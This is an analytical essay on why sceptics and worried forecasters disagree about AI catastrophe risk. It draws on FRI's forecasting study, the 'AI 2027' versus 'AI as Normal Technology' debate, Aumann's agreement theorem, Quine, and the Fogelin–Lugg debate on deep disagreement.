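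Kapoor and Narayanan think developers can't produce strong AGI in a laboratory, because AI will have to learn from use in the real world, which takes time. "AI 2027" argues that automated AI research will get past such obstacles. Its authors' median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan expect humans to remain better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

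It is not a pure double crux, though. Part of the agreement follows from the definition, since an AI that does nearly everything better than people could hardly be normal. Kapoor and Narayanan also think their view might still hold if strong AGI arrived slowly. The two sides also disagree about what would keep powerful AI safe. Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in controls that work even if AI is misaligned. The others trust these controls for weaker systems, but expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so they think solving alignment is essential.

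Their agreement about the near future also makes the dispute harder to settle. If AI beats experts on most tests by 2028, that will fit what both sides said might happen. One reader asked what evidence over the next two or three years would most change each side's mind. The authors say they are working together on measurements that would show early which of the two futures is coming. Kapoor and Narayanan had already said that AI improving itself in a continuing loop would be a sign that they might be wrong. Other signs may be hard to find. A section of their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* is titled "It is hard to understand one worldview when you're committed to another".

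The larger joint texts of 2026 have other purposes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which continues work that governments requested at a 2023 summit, brings many experts together to build a shared understanding of what AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. This gives opponents common evidence to argue from, but a shared assessment need not show what would change any contributor's mind.

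Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a statement that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed in July. According to The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare for AI's* (2026), its core claims are that AI could become "radically more powerful" within a decade, that this could transform the economy more, and much faster, than the Industrial Revolution did, and that people need to prepare now. The word "could" makes such a statement easier to sign. Someone who thinks the transformation has a 10% chance can sign it alongside someone who thinks it has a 90% chance, and readers won't learn why they differ.

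Kokotajlo and Larsen, who co-wrote "AI 2027", have since gone further than they did in their joint text with Kapoor and Narayanan. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they and four co-authors were proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and spreading power across more companies and countries. They also want to force AI companies to be more transparent, which the joint text had supported, but none of its eleven agreements calls for a delay. A delay is urgent for someone who expects strong AGI in the early 2030s, but it would achieve much less if, as Kapoor and Narayanan think, the real world will slow AI down anyway.

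## If no single premise explains the gap, what does?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) 2023 study, sceptics and worried participants spent eight weeks looking for questions whose answers would narrow the gap between their forecasts of catastrophe, which ended at medians of 0.12% and 20%. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find certain dangerous abilities in AI by 2030. FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average, and suggested that the two groups also had different worldviews. Soares had said much the same about his own disagreements, whose roots he called "deep and fractal". But "different worldviews" could mean several things, and each meaning leads to different predictions.

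| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Many small differences add up | Settling one premise closes little of the gap, and many people hold mixed views |
| One background assumption shapes many beliefs | Someone who gives it up changes their mind about several premises at once |
| People have different standards of evidence | They can agree on the facts but not on what would settle a premise |
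| Peers and motives influence opinions | Opinions change when friends, colleagues or interests change, even without new arguments |
| The search was faulty | Better questions, a later deadline or more time would bring people closer |

More than one of these explanations can be true, but how much each contributes affects whether to search again for a single premise. A better search is worth organising if the earlier ones were faulty, but will probably fail if the gap comes mostly from many small differences.

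### When would two people have to agree?

One of the ideas behind double crux is the agreement theorem. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that two people with the same priors must agree if their credences are common knowledge, even if they have seen quite different evidence. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows this, and so on.

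Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin that may be biased. Two people start out treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. Once they share these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both revise their estimate to 1/2.

Now suppose each has made four tosses. One saw three heads and the other three tails, but neither knows how many tosses the other made. Their credences are again 2/3 and 1/3. Each may suspect that the other saw only one toss, and so give more weight to their own four. The theorem implies that if they keep revising and announcing their credences, they will eventually agree. Someone who hears that a colleague puts the risk from AI at 0.12% has a similar problem, because the figure could come from years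 of study or from a first impression.

People who argue about AI risk don't meet Aumann's conditions. They may have different priors. FRI's sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species. Their credences may also not be common knowledge. Aumann says two people can make them so by telling each other, if each trusts what the other says, but in a public debate each may suspect the other of exaggerating. FRI's participants worked together for weeks, so they probably came closer to meeting this condition than most.

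People who disagree may also doubt each other's reasoning. Aumann noted that people can respect each other's intelligence and still suspect each other of systematic errors. He reported the psychologist Amos Tversky's suggestion that people may disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already believe.

People who go on disagreeing may still have started with the same priors, as Lederman shows in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*. Besides a shared prior, Aumann's proof assumes common knowledge of that prior and of the fact that both people update on evidence in the standard way. If we weaken either assumption, two people with the same prior can have common knowledge of each other's credences and still differ. From a lasting disagreement, we can therefore infer that at least one condition has failed, but not which one.

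### Many small differences

Four moderate disagreements, each by a factor of 3.6, multiply to a gap of a factor of about 170. This explanation needs little theory beyond Lewis's point that views usually rest on many considerations. It fits FRI's failure to find a question that closed much of the gap, and it fits the four main points on which the groups differed: how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

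The groups did, however, disagree more on some questions than on others. Both were close to 90% confident that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, so the gap had to come from what they expected to happen after that.

The sceptics also tended to give the more reassuring answer on all four points. This pattern could arise even if the points were unrelated, because FRI had recruited people who disagreed strongly about the conclusion. Suppose that people give each of four premises a probability of either 67% or about 19%, with equal chances and independently of their other answers. One person in 16 ends up with a 20% risk, one in 16 ends up with 0.12%, and everyone else gives a mixture of answers and falls in between. A study that recruits only from the two ends will find two groups that disagree about every premise, although no shared assumption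 connects their answers.

Field did not select survey respondents by their conclusions, so the survey is a better place to look for such a connection. The answers formed two viewpoints, but many respondents held beliefs from both.

### One assumption behind many beliefs

When Tyre imagined discovering that he was on the moon, one fact changed what all his other evidence meant. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave a more general account of how beliefs depend on one another in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he argued that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". A prediction depends on many beliefs. If it fails, at least one of them must be wrong, but the failure doesn't show which.

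Quine compared a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. The belief that there are brick houses on Elm Street is near the edge, and someone who walks down the street and sees none will probably give up that belief and few others. The laws of physics and logic are nearer the middle, where no particular observation bears on them directly. People can keep any belief if they are willing to change enough others, and no belief is immune to revision. In practice, they tend to disturb the whole as little as possible.

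Suppose someone thinks the world changes slowly and therefore expects no AI to run a company's accounts without help before 2030. In 2028, an AI appears to do it. They could decide that the world changes faster than they thought, that accounting is easier than it looks, or that the company's staff were quietly correcting mistakes. Either of the last two explanations would leave most of their other beliefs unchanged.

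This account also explains how people can agree about the near future but not the distant one, since people with different underlying beliefs can still make similar short-term forecasts. In the forecasting tournament that preceded FRI's study, Rosenberg and colleagues found that AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) often agreed about short-term developments but disagreed about extinction.

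Quine's argument is a problem for double crux. Someone who says "if I learned that B was false, I would give up A" is assuming that their other beliefs will stay the same. When B does turn out to be false, they may prefer to change one of those other beliefs and keep A. This may be why one of CFAR's instructors found that beliefs did not always change as predicted.

FRI's best evidence for a shared background assumption comes from its questions about time. The worried group gave a 40% chance of at least one of several severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group thought the danger was concentrated before 2100, whereas the sceptics spread it more evenly over the whole period. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups would give these answers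 if they expected similar things to happen at very different speeds. But the thousand-year question also counted harms short of extinction, such as very low well-being, which may partly explain why the gap shrank.

### No agreed way to settle a premise

Ana and Ben agreed on what the railway timetable listed but not on whether it was good evidence. Fogelin (1985), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, argues that disagreements of this kind can leave people with no way to argue. Ordinary arguments depend on shared beliefs and shared procedures for settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples can look it up in the record book. If one of them refuses to trust any record book, there is little point in continuing the argument.

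Fogelin calls a disagreement *deep* when it comes from a clash between the principles people use to judge everything else. His example is a dispute over racial quotas in which both sides could accept the same history and statistics. Opponents of quotas assume that only individuals can have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. Fogelin saw no way to settle by argument which assumption is right.

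He considered bringing the background principles into the open and discussing them directly, much as double crux does. He rejected this solution because people who look for the source of a deep disagreement find a whole system of beliefs, models and ways of thinking that support one another, rather than one isolated belief. If he is right, a person can trace one crux to another without ever reaching a single premise that underlies the rest.

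Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied that people don't need to start with enough common ground to settle an argument, because arguing can create it. They can find unexpected weaknesses in their own views, do more research, or work out a position that both sides can accept for now. Lugg agreed that nobody could yet resolve the dispute over quotas, but he thought recent debate had brought the two sides closer.

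Parts of the AI dispute look deep in Fogelin's sense. Ngo and Yudkowsky began by discussing AI and ended up arguing about what makes a theory trustworthy. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper, sorts disagreements about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A dispute about how much a theory can prove doesn't fit easily into any of these categories.

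But the two sides also share some procedures. FRI's sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds, and the worried group said that years of progress without such abilities would reassure them. "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" are designing measurements together. This is closer to Lugg's picture than to Fogelin's, though Fogelin did not claim that deep disagreements were common.

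### Friends, colleagues and motives

For both of FRI's groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. FRI thinks the more likely explanation is that people would assume trusted peers had learned something new, though they may instead be deferring to their friends and colleagues.

If so, they would be doing what Aumann's ideal reasoners do. Cowen and Hanson, quoted by Econlib, explain that knowing someone's opinion "provides a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Social influence is therefore not always a sign of poor reasoning.

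It should be possible to tell deference from learning. Suppose a researcher's trusted colleague becomes worried about AI and says the reason is an argument the researcher has already studied and rejected. This should change the researcher's opinion less than if the colleague had seen new evidence, because the researcher has learned less. If the researcher's opinion changes just as much in both cases, they are probably deferring to the colleague rather than learning from them.

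FRI's study can't separate the groups' beliefs from their social circles. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in effective altruism, a movement focused on doing the most good possible. The groups probably differed in friends, training and working habits as well as in their views on AI.

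On the other hand, many of the AI researchers Gates interviewed reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interview is a social event, but it affected these researchers without their colleagues having to change their own minds first.

Motives are even harder to test because it is easy to think of one for anybody. An AI safety researcher's career may depend on the danger being real, and an AI company employee's may depend on the danger being smaller than claimed. A motive explains little unless people's opinions change when their interests do, for example after they move from a company to a university.

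### Was the search at fault?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, suggested after the earlier tournament that participants had not had enough time to absorb unfamiliar arguments about extinction. But participants in the follow-up study spent eight weeks on AI alone, and they understood each other's arguments but barely converged. Soares's roughly hundred hours with Christiano are also evidence against the idea that people just need more time.

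People can search for a long time and still ask the wrong questions. Hardly anyone in the recorded debates asked the other person to imagine being wrong about a possible crux. FRI mostly looked for questions that would have answers by 2030, which may have been too early to reveal much. An uneventful decade will hardly change the mind of someone who expects humans to remain in charge until 2450, because it won't surprise them. A dramatic decade might change their mind a great deal, but they think one is unlikely. When both possibilities are averaged, almost any question about 2030 will look unimportant to them, even if their view depends on the speed of change.

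FRI offers a more general reason for its modest results. It says that when people disagree a lot, probably no single question would be expected to reduce their disagreement much, because if one existed they would already disagree less. This is plausible for questions people can look up today, but less convincing for questions that can't be answered yet. Two people with a pure double crux about the future would stay far apart until the answer was known, and then they would converge.

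FRI also evaluated its questions one at a time and did not measure how the answers were related. Several answers together might close much more of the gap than any one of them, as we would expect if the gap came from many small differences.

### Is trust in long arguments a crux?

FRI's worried participants were more willing than its sceptics to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments were much use for forecasting. This difference is more specific than most of what people call worldview differences, so it is easier to examine as a possible crux.

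Long arguments have more places to go wrong. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten hold is 35%. But Carlsmith's estimate already allows for the length of his argument, because he multiplies the probabilities of his premises. A sceptic may also worry that the probabilities are unreliable or, like Ngo, that the argument leaves out something nobody has considered.

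Distrust of long arguments can't by itself explain a very low estimate unless the distrust is almost total. A hypothetical sceptic might think the risk would be 20% if the worried group's argument were sound and 0.1% if it weren't. If she gives the argument a 5% chance of being sound, she should put the risk at about 1.1%, which is about nine times the sceptics' median of 0.12%. To reach 0.12%, she would have to give the argument about one chance in a thousand of being sound.

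That would be remarkable confidence for someone wary of theories about the distant future, and many participants in both groups stressed how uncertain such forecasts are. A sceptic at 0.12% has therefore probably rejected some of the steps as well, perhaps because she thinks killing every human would be difficult even for a very capable AI. Or she may have reached her forecast without working out what her doubts about long arguments implied.

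Changing how much a worried person trusts long arguments might affect their worry less than one would expect. Someone who became worried by thinking about species that humans drove to extinction can still rely on that much shorter argument. Losing trust in long arguments would affect Carlsmith more, because he rests his case on six premises rather than on the analogy with chimpanzees.

Trusting long arguments more would not always make people more worried, either. Kapoor and Narayanan's case for slow progress is also theoretical, and a sceptic who started to take theory more seriously might find it more convincing than the arguments for worry.

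Evidence could change how much people trust such arguments. FRI would like to know whether people who trust theory more also forecast more accurately, whether the same difference in trust appears in other debates, and whether training or personality explains it. Researchers could also collect old arguments about new technologies and count how many of their conclusions came true. They would have to choose the arguments without looking at the results, since people tend to remember great successes and embarrassing failures.

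A worried person might object that no earlier technology resembled an AI that makes its own plans, so the record doesn't apply. The sceptic would hear this as another theoretical argument, and Fogelin would expect the discussion to stop there. But the worried person and the sceptic could still agree in advance which past cases were similar enough to count, and Lugg would regard that as progress even if they later disagreed about the result.

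Most of FRI's questions will have answers in 2030, when it should be clearer which group is better at forecasting AI over a few years. FRI leaves open how much that should affect anyone's trust in the better group's forecast for 2100. For now, some people on each side seem to depend on a premise about how far long arguments can be trusted. This premise is a poor candidate for a double crux, because sceptics who came to trust long arguments would probably still reject some of the steps, and many worried people who stopped trusting them would still have shorter reasons to worry.

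### Is a worldview one belief or many?

A belief about how fast the world changes is a better candidate for a hidden crux. Someone who expects slow change will tend to think that AI will take longer to surpass people, that governments have time to respond, and that a plan to kill everyone would meet many delays. This belief would then underlie several disagreements that people usually discuss separately. It would explain why the two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years than over the rest of this century. If people judged each new argument by an assumption they weren't discussing, that would also explain why arguments about individual premises changed so few minds.

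There is also a good case that "worldview" is only a name for many differences. People often infer someone's worldview from their opinions about AI and then use it to explain those opinions, which is circular. The differences in outlook between FRI's two groups don't have to go together, since a person can expect the world to change slowly and still enjoy long theoretical arguments. Members of the same FRI group also disagreed about which dangers were most likely. Christiano thought the danger from misaligned AI was almost independent of takeoff speed, so speed can't be everyone's crux. On this view, people who look beneath one difference will find several smaller ones, as Soares's word "fractal" suggests.

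A survey that didn't select people by their conclusions could help decide between these possibilities. Respondents would say how fast they expect the world to change, then give their credence in each premise. If the belief about speed is what connects the premises, the other answers should be much less correlated among people who share that belief. Knowing that someone is worried about AI's goals, for example, would no longer help much in predicting their view of governments. If the correlations stayed just as strong, something else would be connecting the answers. If the answers were hardly correlated to begin with, the many-differences explanation would look more plausible.

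Researchers could also follow people who change their minds. Someone who stops believing that the world changes slowly should revise several estimates at once, including some that nobody has argued with them about. If a worldview is only a collection of separate beliefs, persuading someone that AI will have dangerous goals should not change their opinion of governments.

The quickest test is to apply CFAR's resonating step to the background assumption. A sceptic would imagine learning that AI will transform the world within twenty years, a worried person would imagine learning that it will take four centuries, and each would then estimate the risk again. If the sceptic's estimate rose from 0.12% to nearly 20%, and the worried person's fell to nearly 0.12%, they would have found a double crux that no individual premise had revealed. If the sceptic's estimate rose only to 0.5%, most of the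 disagreement would come from something else. Writing down their estimates for each premise as well would show them which ones had moved.
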